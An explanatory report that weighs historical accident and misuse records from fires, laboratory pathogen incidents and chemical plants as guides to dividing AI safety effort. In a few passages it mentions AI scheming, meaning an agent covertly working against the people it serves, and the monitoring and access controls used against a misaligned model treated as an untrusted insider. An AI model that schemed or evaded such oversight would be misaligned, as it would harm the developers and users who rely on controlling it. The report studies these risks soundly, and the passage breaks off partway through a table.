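# Accident and misuse base rates as guides to AI safety priorities

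## What is the argument from accident and misuse base rates?

AI safety aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers and funders divide their effort between preventing accidents, where a system does damage that nobody wanted, and preventing misuse, where a person uses a working system to harm others. AI is too new to have a long record of disasters that could settle how to divide that effort, but biologists, chemical manufacturers and software companies have logged harmful events for decades, and many of their logs separate accidental from deliberate harm. The argument from base rates is that these logs should guide spending on AI safety. By this argument, if accidents have outnumbered attacks by ten to one in other fields, most of the effort should go to preventing accidents.

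### The basic terms

Fires make a convenient everyday example, since American fire departments report causes as well as losses.

An *accident* is harm that nobody involved intended, including harm from carelessness or broken rules, such as a fire started by a pan left on the stove. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Fire Causes (2014-2023)* reports 167,800 cooking fires in American homes in 2023. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with a technology, as an arsonist does with petrol and a lighter. The agency's *Nonresidential Building Fire Causes (2014-2023)* reports 14,300 intentional fires in shops, offices and other nonresidential buildings that year.

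A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the *reference class*. According to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Outside and Vehicle Fire Causes*, 4.2% of American vehicle fires in 2023 were intentional. The 4.2% is a base rate, and the year's roughly 210,500 vehicle fires are its reference class. The same page lists 42.7% as unintentional, so the *accident-to-misuse ratio* (accidental events divided by deliberate ones in the same record) is about ten to one.

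*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could occur. A large state will have more fire deaths than a small one even if its residents are more careful, so analysts divide deaths by population. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* page gives a national rate of 13.1 fire deaths per million people in 2023.

Writers on AI draw these lines in different places. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues tied accidents to "poor design of real-world AI systems". Grey and Segerie, in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), treat accidents as something that worsens every other risk rather than as a main category. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) even counts a patient's reliance on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice as "misuse", though it is an accident under the definition above. Writers also disagree about where to put misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims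 or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. One complaint in the forum discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* is that "accident" makes misalignment sound minor. Because the categories differ, ratios of accidents to misuse from different classification schemes do not measure the same thing.

### What depends on the split

Accidents and misuse call for different work, and often for different people. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts worried about misuse look at the motives, incentives and access of a malicious individual, while those worried about accidents look at the competence and caution of an engineer. Misuse analysts borrow from biotechnology and other fields with dangerous dual uses. Accident analysts turn to machine learning researchers and ask for systems that people can interpret and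 that do not fail catastrophically in new conditions.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, the AI company Google DeepMind, plans to address misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, the company trains models to refuse harmful requests, monitors users for signs of attack, restricts dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and guards the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) against theft. Against misalignment, it works on better human oversight of what models do and on training that holds up in unfamiliar situations. The two lists overlap a little, because monitoring and access control also limit the damage from a misaligned model, which Shah and colleagues propose to treat as an untrusted insider. Most of the other work helps with one problem much more than the other.

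Accidents and misuse also call for different policy tools. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that "Insurers will never replace the police." Liability insurance can push a company to prevent accidents, but a company cannot buy cover for its own deliberate attacks.

Developers already have to choose a split between types of harm, whether or not they have data. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The example caps the probability of harm without human malice at 1 in 20,000, then allots half of that to mistakes and half to scheming, in which an AI agent covertly works against the people it serves. These shares limit risk rather than allocate spending, though a developer would have to spend money to stay within them.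 An equal split is a natural choice for someone who doesn't know which harm is more common, and using a measured base rate looks like an improvement.

### The outside view

The case for using base rates at all comes largely from the psychology of forecasting. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of work, he asked each member to write down how long the rest would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about comparable teams Fox had known. About 40% had never finished. Fox could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated Kahneman's group slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later.

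Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named the two ways of forecasting. The team took the *inside view* when it reasoned from its own plan and progress. Fox took the *outside view* when he set the plan aside and looked at what had happened to similar projects. A forecaster who knows only what class a case belongs to should predict the average for that class. Kahneman calls this the baseline prediction and describes it as an anchor, which the forecaster then adjusts for the particulars of the case.

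Fox's survey was informal, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of its forecast "surely a fluke". He claims only that the outside view will generally show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

In AI safety, the inside view starts from what models can do, how they fail and who might want to abuse them, while the outside view starts from how other powerful technologies have hurt people, and in what proportions.

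### The reference class problem

Kahneman's condition is hard to meet because every event belongs to many classes. Suppose a fire destroys a car, the dry grass around it and the empty house next door, and an insurer wants to estimate the probability that someone set it deliberately. In 2023, 4.2% of vehicle fires and 22.4% of outside fires were deliberate. The U.S. Fire Administration found that intentional acts were the leading cause of fires in vacant homes between 2013 and 2015, at 34%. The insurer's starting estimate varies eightfold depending on the class chosen, even though each figure fairly describes its own class.

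The ratio of accidental to deliberate harm also depends on the year chosen. Based on fire departments' reports, there were an estimated 8,800 intentional fires in nonresidential buildings in 2014, 18,900 in 2022 and 14,300 in 2023. Cooking fires in those buildings grew much more slowly, from 29,000 in 2014 to 35,800 in 2022, before falling to 33,300 in 2023. The ratio of cooking fires to intentional ones therefore fell from 3.3 to 1.9, then rose to 2.3.

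These differences would change how a laboratory allocates its safety staff. If it divided 100 people in proportion to the vehicle-fire ratio, it would assign 91 to accidents, compared with 64 under the outside-fire ratio of 1.8 to one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there is never a clearly correct reference class and that the choice "comes down to the analyst's intuition". They think the difficulty varies by subject. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of car accidents might shift by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.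 Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is the extreme case, with no reference class at all. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on such risks could not agree even after months of trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

Hickman, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replied that probabilities remain useful without a clear reference class, because they let others check over time who forecasts well. That is a reasonable defence of forecasting in general, but it helps less with a spending decision made before the results come in.

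Estimating the ratio of accidents to attacks from past data requires weaker assumptions than estimating the absolute probability of either. If AI made both a hundred times more common, every historical rate would be useless, but the ratio between them would be unchanged. The ratio becomes unreliable only when a new technology changes the frequency of one by a larger factor than the other.

### Who appeals to the record

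People on both sides cite history, usually without estimating the ratio of accidents to misuse. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig drew on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems to warn the American military that complex new technologies would produce accidents as well as sabotage. He argued that deterrence discourages attackers but does nothing to prevent accidents, and he called for "reallocating some of the immense energy our military invests in preparing for malevolence". He based this recommendation about how to divide effort between accidents and misuse on the historical record, but he also wrote that nobody can reliably estimate the risks.

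A later commentary from the same Washington think tank, CNAS (2022), urged the United States and China to work together on AI accidents, citing a log of more than 1,200 reports of AI systems causing real-world problems, from car crashes to biased hiring. These reports are evidence that failures happen, but they can't establish what share of effort failures deserve without a measure of exposure and a matching count of misuse.

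In biosecurity, Lynn Klotz's *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) uses laboratory incident data to argue that human error is the main cause of potential exposures among laboratory workers. With at least 14 laboratories studying bird flu strains that spread among mammals, Klotz considered an escape fairly likely over time. *Proposal*, a forum post that recommends describing unaligned AI as an accident risk, applies the same reasoning to an everyday example. One of its characters compares a person worried about AI accidents to car manufacturers, who worry more about crashes than about cars being used as weapons.

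Shah and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this history. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well on the mistakes of AI systems. They therefore leave AI mistakes out of their plan and concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They concede that severe harm from mistakes looks rare partly because they set a high bar for "severe". Their inference also depends on developers applying these practices to AI despite commercial pressure and the current pace of model releases.

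Some writers doubt that past frequencies deserve much trust. A discussion of biological threats in an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that before COVID-19, many people thought of a catastrophic pandemic as a once-a-century event. According to the article, "such assumptions should no longer hold," partly because people now live closer to wildlife.

### The argument in four premises

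None of these writers makes the whole argument. Joined together, the parts they use run as follows:

1. People have measured the past ratio of accidents to misuse well.
2. Counts of events track amounts of harm.
3. AI resembles the fields that the ratio comes from.
4. Effort should follow expected harm, meaning the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity.

If all four premises hold, AI safety effort should be split between accidents and misuse in their historical ratio. Fires show how each premise can fail, even though fire investigators usually have a burnt object to examine.

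The ratio of accidents to misuse can be hard to measure. Investigators could not determine the cause of 25.6% of outside fires in 2023. If all of those were accidental, the ratio of accidental to intentional fires would be 2.9 to one. If all were intentional, it would be 0.8 to one, and intentional fires would outnumber accidental ones. There is even more room for error when a company or laboratory can keep an embarrassing event secret.

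Counts can also mislead about harm. Claims Journal (2012) reprinted federal figures for home fires between 2008 and 2010, in which deliberate fires killed 8.3 people per 1,000 fires and all other fires killed 3.3. The average deliberate fire also did $21,320 of damage, against $11,800 for the rest. At those death rates, a record with ten accidental fires for every deliberate one would contain about four deaths from accidental fires for every death from a deliberate fire. The gap in injuries was much smaller, at 34.6 per 1,000 fires against 26.0, so the size of the correction depends on the type of harm.

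The most contested premise is that AI resembles older technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a version of it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which examines accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment on the assumption that people and organisations stay in control of AI. Their conclusions about remedies differ greatly from those that follow from thinking of AI as humanlike. Their position is compatible with their doubts about extinction forecasts, because one can think AI is ordinary enough to learn about from history and still think history contains no precedent for the end of humanity.

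The argument infers where effort should go from where most harm occurs, but the largest source of harm is not always where the next dollar prevents the most. Classifying an event as accident or misuse also doesn't determine which work would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Nobody intended the death, so it counts as an accident, and early commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when their new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural cause, meaning one that comes from incentives and competition, and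 conclude that technical investment alone would not have removed it.

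## What do biology laboratory records show?

Biology has records of both accidents and misuse, but almost every source covers only one of them. Some governments require laboratories to report mishaps, medical researchers have collected published cases of infection, and terrorism researchers keep lists of attacks. These sources also count different things, such as sick students, spilled samples and terrorist plots, which makes it hard to calculate an accident-to-misuse ratio from them. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) puts 71 events, including both accidents and attacks, into one list under similar rules. This allows a fairer comparison than any two separate lists, but the separate lists are larger and give a better idea of what a typical accident or attack involves.

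### Infections and escapes

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections acquired through laboratory work, involving 51 different pathogens. Eight of the infected people died. The cases come from a search of the medical literature and three online collections of incidents, covering sources in English, Chinese and German. The count excludes exposures that did not lead to infection.

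Half of the infections, 154, came from *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning. The largest outbreak infected 109 people across 38 American states, including students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. Only one of the 154 people died. Some rarer germs were far deadlier. Both people who caught plague died, as did three of the seven who caught the meningitis bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*. Blacksell and colleagues traced 69% of all infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or unsuitable protective equipment, and 7% to needle pricks.

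The review also covers 16 escapes of germs from containment. Most of them infected nobody. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in 2003 and 2004, causing one case in Singapore, one in Taiwan and 11 in Beijing. In 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella*, a bacterium that people usually catch from livestock. It infected 10,528 people. Blacksell and colleagues exclude the Lanzhou infections from their total of 309, which would otherwise be about 35 times as large.

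A review like this can include only what somebody chose to publish, but Canada requires every laboratory licensed to handle human pathogens to report its incidents to the government. In *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025) analysed the 185 reports received in 2024. They confirmed 71 events in which a total of 132 people came into contact with a pathogen or toxin. (Laboratory regulators call such contact an "exposure", a different sense of the word from an amount of activity.) One event led to a confirmed infection, with *Staphylococcus aureus*, and two more led to suspected infections.

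Unlike most other biological records, the Canadian figures include a measure of activity, the number of active licences. In 2024, Canada had 1,052 active licences and 67.5 confirmed contacts per 1,000 licences. The average from 2016 to 2023 was 55.5, but the yearly rate has ranged from 38.2 to 95.4, so the rise could be due to chance. From 2016 to 2024, laboratories had 507 confirmed contacts and 14 confirmed infections, so an analyst who counts contacts as accidents will find about 36 times as many as one who counts infections.

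Canadian laboratories cited human factors in 62% of the 2024 events. This category includes slips of attention and cut corners, both of which count as accidents. None of the ten event types in the Canadian system is specific to deliberate harm, so the ratio of misuse to accidents cannot be calculated from its data alone.

### Thefts, losses and releases

The United States comes closer to recording both accidents and misuse. Its Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, regulates work with germs and toxins that pose a severe threat, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss (failure to account for material) or release (a worker's contact with the material, or its escape past the primary containment barriers). Of these, theft is the closest to misuse.

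Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs* quotes the 2019 totals from an official report to Congress. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report gives the number of people who received health services afterwards, such as check-ups, tests and preventive drugs. The 2020 figures come from USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021), and the 2024 figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program.

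| Year | Thefts | Losses | Releases | People given health services | People who fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 13 | 219 | 1,076 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 13 | 158 | 483 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 | 945 | 0 |

Most of the losses were record-keeping errors. The FBI investigated all 13 losses from 2020 and found no link to crime. Laboratory staff had made accounting errors in four cases and destroyed samples by mistake in nine. The Federal Select Agent Program attributed the 13 losses from 2019 to discrepancies in inventories and records. In 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), one laboratory recovered its missing material and the other eight had record-keeping problems.

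The three years together contain 650 releases and no thefts, so a ratio of releases to thefts can't be calculated directly. The absence of thefts still gives a rough upper limit on how many to expect. If thefts happen independently and the expected number over three years were three, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. Taking three as the limit gives more than 200 releases for every theft.

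This would be a poor guide to harm. The 650 releases made one person ill, a worker who caught the bacterium *Coxiella burnetii* from infected animals in 2020 and fully recovered. The harm from a theft could range from none to thousands of deaths.

Many of the releases also happened outside the specialised laboratories usually associated with dangerous research. In 2024, 190 of the 273 reports came from laboratories not registered with the program, such as clinical laboratories that discover a dangerous germ in a patient's sample. Such laboratories reported 89 releases in 2020, and in 84 of them staff had handled the material outside a safety cabinet or similar protection. An estimate of the accident rate for registered laboratories should start from the other 83 releases in 2024.

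Security may partly explain the absence of thefts. The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access to the listed germs and toxins, and in 2024 the program turned away 18 people. It also notified the FBI of 14 security matters that year. Apart from the losses and some misplaced material, these involved a trespasser who never entered the registered area, a former employee associated with a loss, and a suspected phishing email. If the checks prevent thefts, the count of zero reflects the theft rate at protected laboratories, and thefts could be more common without that protection.

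### Biological attacks

The Global Terrorism Database lists 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, 21 of them in the United States. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806.

Other researchers get different totals. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 38 biological events in the same database over the same years, out of more than 200,000 terrorist events. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, which covers violent groups and individuals other than states, finds 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 analysis with 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and 24 "biocrimes" from 1990 to 2015. Many of those events were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody, and only one of the 42 terrorist incidents killed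 anyone. The number of attacks therefore varies almost fourfold between sources, but the number of deaths is small in each of these sources that reports it.

A few cases dominate the record. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement in Oregon contaminated food with *Salmonella*, making 751 people ill and putting 45 of them in hospital. Nobody died, and Manheim and Lewis think the group wanted to incapacitate people briefly. If the Global Terrorism Database counts all the victims, this attack accounts for 93% of its injuries.

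In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax and with botulinum toxin. It had more money than almost any terrorist group, and both attempts failed. Investigators learned of them only after the sect carried out a successful chemical attack.

In 2001, letters carried anthrax spores to prominent American politicians. Manheim and Lewis report 22 infections and five deaths. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports 17 infections and five deaths, which would match if the 17 counts only survivors.

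Whether accidents or misuse caused more harm depends on whether one leak is counted. Blacksell and colleagues' 309 infections come to about 14 a year, slightly fewer than the terrorism database's 815 deaths and injuries, which come to about 16 a year. Adding the Lanzhou leak raises the accidental figure to nearly 500 a year, about 30 times the misuse figure. Both lists also consist largely of *Salmonella* cases, which rarely kill, so they reveal little about the germs that worry biosecurity specialists most.

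### Accidents and attacks in one list

Manheim and Lewis avoided this problem by including only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Their rule excludes the Rajneeshee attack and many routine laboratory infections. They covered events from 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and searched government reports, books, news stories and academic papers, though not systematically. Of the 71 events they found, 28 fall between 2003 and 2006, partly because a group called the Sunshine Project requested university records from those years.

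Of the 71 entries, 65 are accidental and six are deliberate, a ratio of 10.8 to one. The deliberate entries are:

- South Africa's alleged use of cholera in the late 1970s
- Rhodesia's alleged use of anthrax and other agents in the late 1970s
- alleged tests on people in Iraq in the 1980s
- Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack of 1993
- alleged tests on people in North Korea from the 2000s onward
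- the American anthrax letters of 2001

The accidental entries vary enormously in severity, but the count gives a single needle prick the same weight as an error involving thousands of laboratories. In 34 entries, at least one person became infected. Nine more involved infections only in animals, including a 2007 leak of foot-and-mouth virus from a British research site that led farmers to slaughter herds at four locations. One was a possible infection. The other 21 were exposures without infection, missing specimens, breaches of containment and similar events. In one of these, a company preparing test kits in 2004 and 2005 mistakenly sent a pandemic influenza strain from 1957 to more than 6,000 laboratories, but nobody caught it.

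The ratio of accidents to attacks depends heavily on how a few entries are counted. Manheim and Lewis mark five of the 71 as credible allegations with varying support, and four of those five are classed as deliberate. Excluding all five would leave 64 accidents and two attacks, raising the ratio to 32 to one. Three entries classed as accidents concern missing specimens, two of them missing mice, and counting all three as thefts would lower the ratio to 6.9 to one. Rhodesia has a single entry, although its government reportedly released cholera at least twice and anthrax at least once. Separate entries for each release would give 65 accidents and eight attacks, or about eight to one.

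Counting deaths changes the picture more. Only nine entries matter for this calculation.

| Event | Type | Deaths in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | Accident | 1 |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accident | 100 or more |
| Haemorrhagic fever virus, Oblivskaya, 1999 | Alleged accident | 6 |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Accident | 1 |
| Ebola, Russia, 2004 | Accident | 1 |
| Plague, Chicago, 2009 | Accident | 1 |
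| **Accidental total, without influenza** | | **110 or more** |
| Anthrax and other agents, Rhodesia, late 1970s | Alleged attack | 82 or more |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Attack | 5 |
| **Deliberate total** | | **87 or more** |
| Influenza, worldwide, 1977–78 | Accident, origin disputed | None given; "millions infected" |

Excluding the influenza epidemic, accidents caused only 1.3 times as many deaths as deliberate events. That ratio depends on counting the anthrax outbreak in Rhodesia as deliberate. Researchers have disagreed about whether the outbreak was natural, although Manheim and Lewis think recent analyses strongly suggest that it was not. Without the alleged events, there are 104 accidental deaths and five deliberate ones, a ratio of 21 to one.

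With the influenza epidemic included, accidents caused millions of infections and misuse caused thousands. Manheim and Lewis list no death toll for the epidemic, so the size of the lead in deaths depends on how lethal the virus was. If it killed one in every 1,000 people it infected, each million infections would add 1,000 accidental deaths, and the first million would raise the ratio of accident deaths to misuse deaths from 1.3 to almost 13.

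An AI developer who divided 100 safety staff in proportion to these figures would assign 92 to accidents based on the number of events, or 56 based on the number of deaths excluding influenza. Including influenza deaths would put nearly all 100 on accidents.

### Events that resist sorting

The events with the largest numbers in the list are hard to classify as accident or misuse. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk because of a miscommunication about a filter that workers had removed for cleaning. The deaths were unintended, so this was an accident, but the facility was producing anthrax for missiles in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Either more careful maintenance or closing the weapons programme would have prevented the deaths.

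The alleged Oblivskaya accident also happened in a weapons programme. Together the two events account for 106 of the 110 accidental deaths outside the influenza epidemic. An analyst who counts weapons programmes as misuse, because they exist to cause harm, would reclassify those deaths as deliberate, leaving four accidental deaths and 193 deliberate ones. The developer with 100 safety staff would then assign two of them to accidents.

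Older cases suggest that weapons work regularly leads to accidents. Manheim and Lewis cite a review of medical records from the American weapons programme that found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969. Three people there died after accidental infections, in 1951, 1959 and 1964. In 1971 a Soviet test of a smallpox weapon on an island infected people on a passing ship, who carried the disease ashore. The authorities contained the outbreak by quarantining thousands of people and vaccinating more than 50,000. Manheim and Lewis conclude that the danger of such accidents depends on the number and size of weapons programmes, which outsiders do not know.

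The 1977 influenza strain closely matched one that had circulated around 1950. Researchers are nearly certain that human action brought it back, but they do not know what the action was. Manheim and Lewis consider three explanations reasonable: somebody released the virus on purpose, it escaped from weapons work or related research, or a live vaccine infected people. Under the vaccine explanation, doctors deliberately gave people the virus but did not intend an epidemic, so the event would still be an accident. If somebody released it as a weapon, the biggest event in the list would count as misuse, and misuse would lead by a huge margin. Manheim and Lewis classify it as an accident but list the type of programme as unclear.

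The 2001 letters are easier to classify, because the sender meant harm. Investigators later concluded that the attacker was an American biodefence researcher who stole an anthrax sample from his own laboratory and grew more of it. He had the sample and the skill to use it because his government funded defensive research. Manheim and Lewis observe that terrorist groups without this kind of access have never successfully used a pathogen with serious weapons potential. They suggest that governments could reduce the threat by training fewer scientists to grow such pathogens, and they warn that a large biodefence effort may create more risk of terrorism than it removes. Cutting back the research would probably also reduce accidents, so it is hard to say whether a safety budget should count this as preventing accidents or preventing misuse.

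An insider's attack can look like a laboratory accident. *From pandemics to preparedness* describes a 1997 outbreak of the dysentery bacterium *Shigella* among laboratory workers as a warning about insider threats and intentional misuse. A reviewer who knew only where the victims worked might classify such an outbreak as an accident.

Manheim and Lewis do not treat their own count as a guide to priorities. They have moderate confidence that accidental infections during research are the most common type of event, but they think it "far less likely that they are the most worrisome." They describe the risk from laboratory accidents as clear but small, and the risk from developing biological weapons as hard to quantify. Deliberate use is rare, but they consider it an important part of the overall risk because it could be devastating. They also worry that a government fighting for its existence,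 as Rhodesia's was, could use biological weapons again, though such wars have become less common.

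## What do chemical industry records show?

Base rates already figure in an American dispute over public information about chemical plants. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed removing the map from the agency's public database of hazardous sites and allowing searches only by county, partly to keep the information from people who might misuse it. EDGI (2026), a network of researchers who monitor federal environmental data, objected that accidental releases happen more often than intentional ones, so communities benefit from knowing where the dangerous sites are. The records support EDGI's claim about frequency, but they don't show whether a map helps neighbours prepare more than it helps attackers choose a target.

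### Accidental releases

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent agency that investigates chemical accidents, has required companies to report serious releases since March 2020. A release qualifies if it kills or seriously injures someone or causes at least $1 million in property damage. Companies have eight hours to report it, according to the CSB's reporting form (2024).

Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* counts more than 650 reported accidents between April 2020 and May 2026. Of these, 103 were fatal, 355 caused injuries and 314 caused substantial property damage, with some accidents in more than one group. The death toll is at least 103 and probably higher, since one accident can kill several people.

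The EPA keeps a separate record of accidents that caused deaths, injuries or property damage, covering only sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. *RMP 10 Year Accident Data Results (2004-2013)* lists 1,517 of these accidents over ten years. The EPA also publishes the number of registered sites, so accident rates can be calculated. In 2014 there were 147 accidents at 12,396 sites, or 11.9 per 1,000. In 2023 there were 81 at 11,510 sites, or 7.0 per 1,000. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), 335 accidents in that decade had effects beyond the site boundary.

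Of the two American records, the EPA's count fell while the CSB's rose from 83 accidents in 2021 to 133 in 2025, according to the trade magazine PCI's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026). Accidents with a death or serious injury rose from 60 to 91. The agencies cover different sites over different years, so the two trends could both be real. Some of the CSB's increase may also come from companies learning to comply with its reporting rule, which was new in 2020.

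In the European Union, the Seveso Directive governs sites with large stocks of dangerous substances. Member states must report an accident if, for example, it kills one person, puts six people on the site in hospital for at least a day, or does €2 million of damage there. The European Commission's eMARS database holds more than 1,000 of these reports. It is a poor source of data on attacks, because intentional acts are in principle not "major accidents" under the directive, according to an accident bulletin from the JRC, the Commission's research centre. The bulletin still includes an attack on an oil depot, because the attack held lessons for preventing accidents.

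### Attacks on plants

Researchers looking for attacks on chemical sites have had to search many databases built for other purposes. In *Analysis of physical and cyber security-related events*, Casson Moreno, Reniers and colleagues (2018) searched industrial accident databases for words such as "sabotage", "theft" and "terrorist", translated into the language of each database. They added events from the Global Terrorism Database, a database of attacks on industrial control systems, news stories and scientific papers. They found 300 deliberate events between 1970 and 2017 that affected chemical plants, pipelines, hazardous cargo and related sites such as power stations and waterworks.

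About 11% of the 300 events were digital attacks. The rest were physical, and explosives were the most common method. Terrorism was the most common type of threat, followed by vandalism and theft. The sources gave too little detail to identify the type of threat for 30 events. Europe had 44% of the events and the Americas 26%, which Casson Moreno and colleagues think may partly reflect differences in how regions report incidents.

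Casson Moreno and colleagues define a deliberate event broadly. The person responsible must have meant to interfere with a site's normal operation, but need not have meant to release anything dangerous. A gang that drills into a pipeline to steal fuel therefore counts, as does a bomber. The researchers also warn that thefts are very common and that many never reach the databases.

One of their sources, the French government's ARIA database, covers both accidents and attacks, so the two can be compared within a single record. ARIA held more than 40,000 events, of which 61 met the definition of a deliberate event. That ratio of about 650 to one is 60 times the ratio of accidents to attacks in Manheim and Lewis's list of pathogen exposures. Some of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. The 40,000 include events outside the chemical industry and events that could have done harm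 but didn't, while the 61 include only attacks on chemical and related sites that a keyword search could find.

Digital attacks are especially easy to miss. Casson Moreno and colleagues searched the industrial accident databases for them and found none there, so an analyst who used only those databases would conclude that hackers had never attacked a chemical site. Two years later, *Analysis of past cybersecurity-related incidents in the process industry and the like* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2020) assembled 78 digital security incidents at chemical, petrochemical, energy and water sites. That is more than twice the earlier study's total, although the two studies did not cover exactly the same industries.

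In another study of attacks on industrial sites, Iaiani, Casson Moreno and colleagues (2021) found that gates for staff and vehicles were key to physical security. Insiders with permission to enter could bypass these gates, and insiders carried out several of the successful attacks. The company involved in the chemical industry's deadliest event also blamed an insider.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The reaction heated the tank until its safety valve opened. Most of the contents escaped as gas over about two hours and drifted across the city while residents slept.

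The plant had several safeguards against such a release, but none worked that night. Managers had shut down the chemical's refrigeration system. A scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby and could not have handled that much. A flare tower meant to burn the gas was out of service because workers had removed a section of its pipe.

The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the gas, and Indian authorities later recognised 5,295 for compensation. Campaigners put the total above 20,000, including people who died of their injuries over the following years. More than half a million people reported injuries. The American company Union Carbide held just over half the shares in the plant's owner, Union Carbide India Limited, and settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989.

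Investigators agree that water caused the reaction but disagree about how it got into the tank. On the evening of the disaster, workers were flushing pipes with water without the metal discs meant to seal off the section they were cleaning. Indian government scientists concluded in 1985 that this water could have flowed through connected pipes into the tank.

Union Carbide blames sabotage. In 1988 Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant for the company, argued that a disgruntled employee had unscrewed a pressure gauge and attached a water hose directly to the tank. A supervisor remembered finding the gauge missing the next morning. Kalelkar also argued that water from the pipe cleaning would have had to rise about three metres and pass through a closed valve, and that investigators later found one of the connecting pipes dry.

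This makes a direct connection physically plausible, but the evidence that somebody made one on purpose is weak. Much of it comes from interviews that Union Carbide's investigators held more than a year later, and former workers at the plant dispute the account. The company has never proved sabotage in court. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven of the Indian company's former managers of causing death by negligence. Even if there was a saboteur, a working refrigeration system, scrubber and flare tower would probably have made the disaster much smaller.

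Even if the sabotage theory is correct, the ratio depends on how misuse is defined. Kalelkar believed that the employee wanted to spoil a batch of chemicals, not to poison the city. If only intended deaths count as misuse, the thousands of deaths would still be accidental. Under Casson Moreno and colleagues' definition, which requires only an intention to interfere with the plant, the same event would be an attack.

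### How many people have chemical terrorists killed?

Most chemical terrorism has happened away from chemical plants, in attacks where people threw acid, poisoned food or water, or released gas in public places. Several teams have counted these attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, but the death tolls they report differ widely.

*Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015* (Santos, El Zahran and colleagues, 2019) found 292 chemical attacks among 156,772 terrorist incidents. The attacks killed an average of seven people each, which implies a total of about 2,000. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks* (Tin, Granholm and colleagues, 2021) found 347 chemical attacks and 921 deaths. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) found 353 attacks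 and only 44 deaths.

| Study | Years | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | 1970–2015 | 292 | about 2,000 (implied) | 7 |
| Tin and colleagues | 1970–2018 | 347 | 921 | 2.7 |
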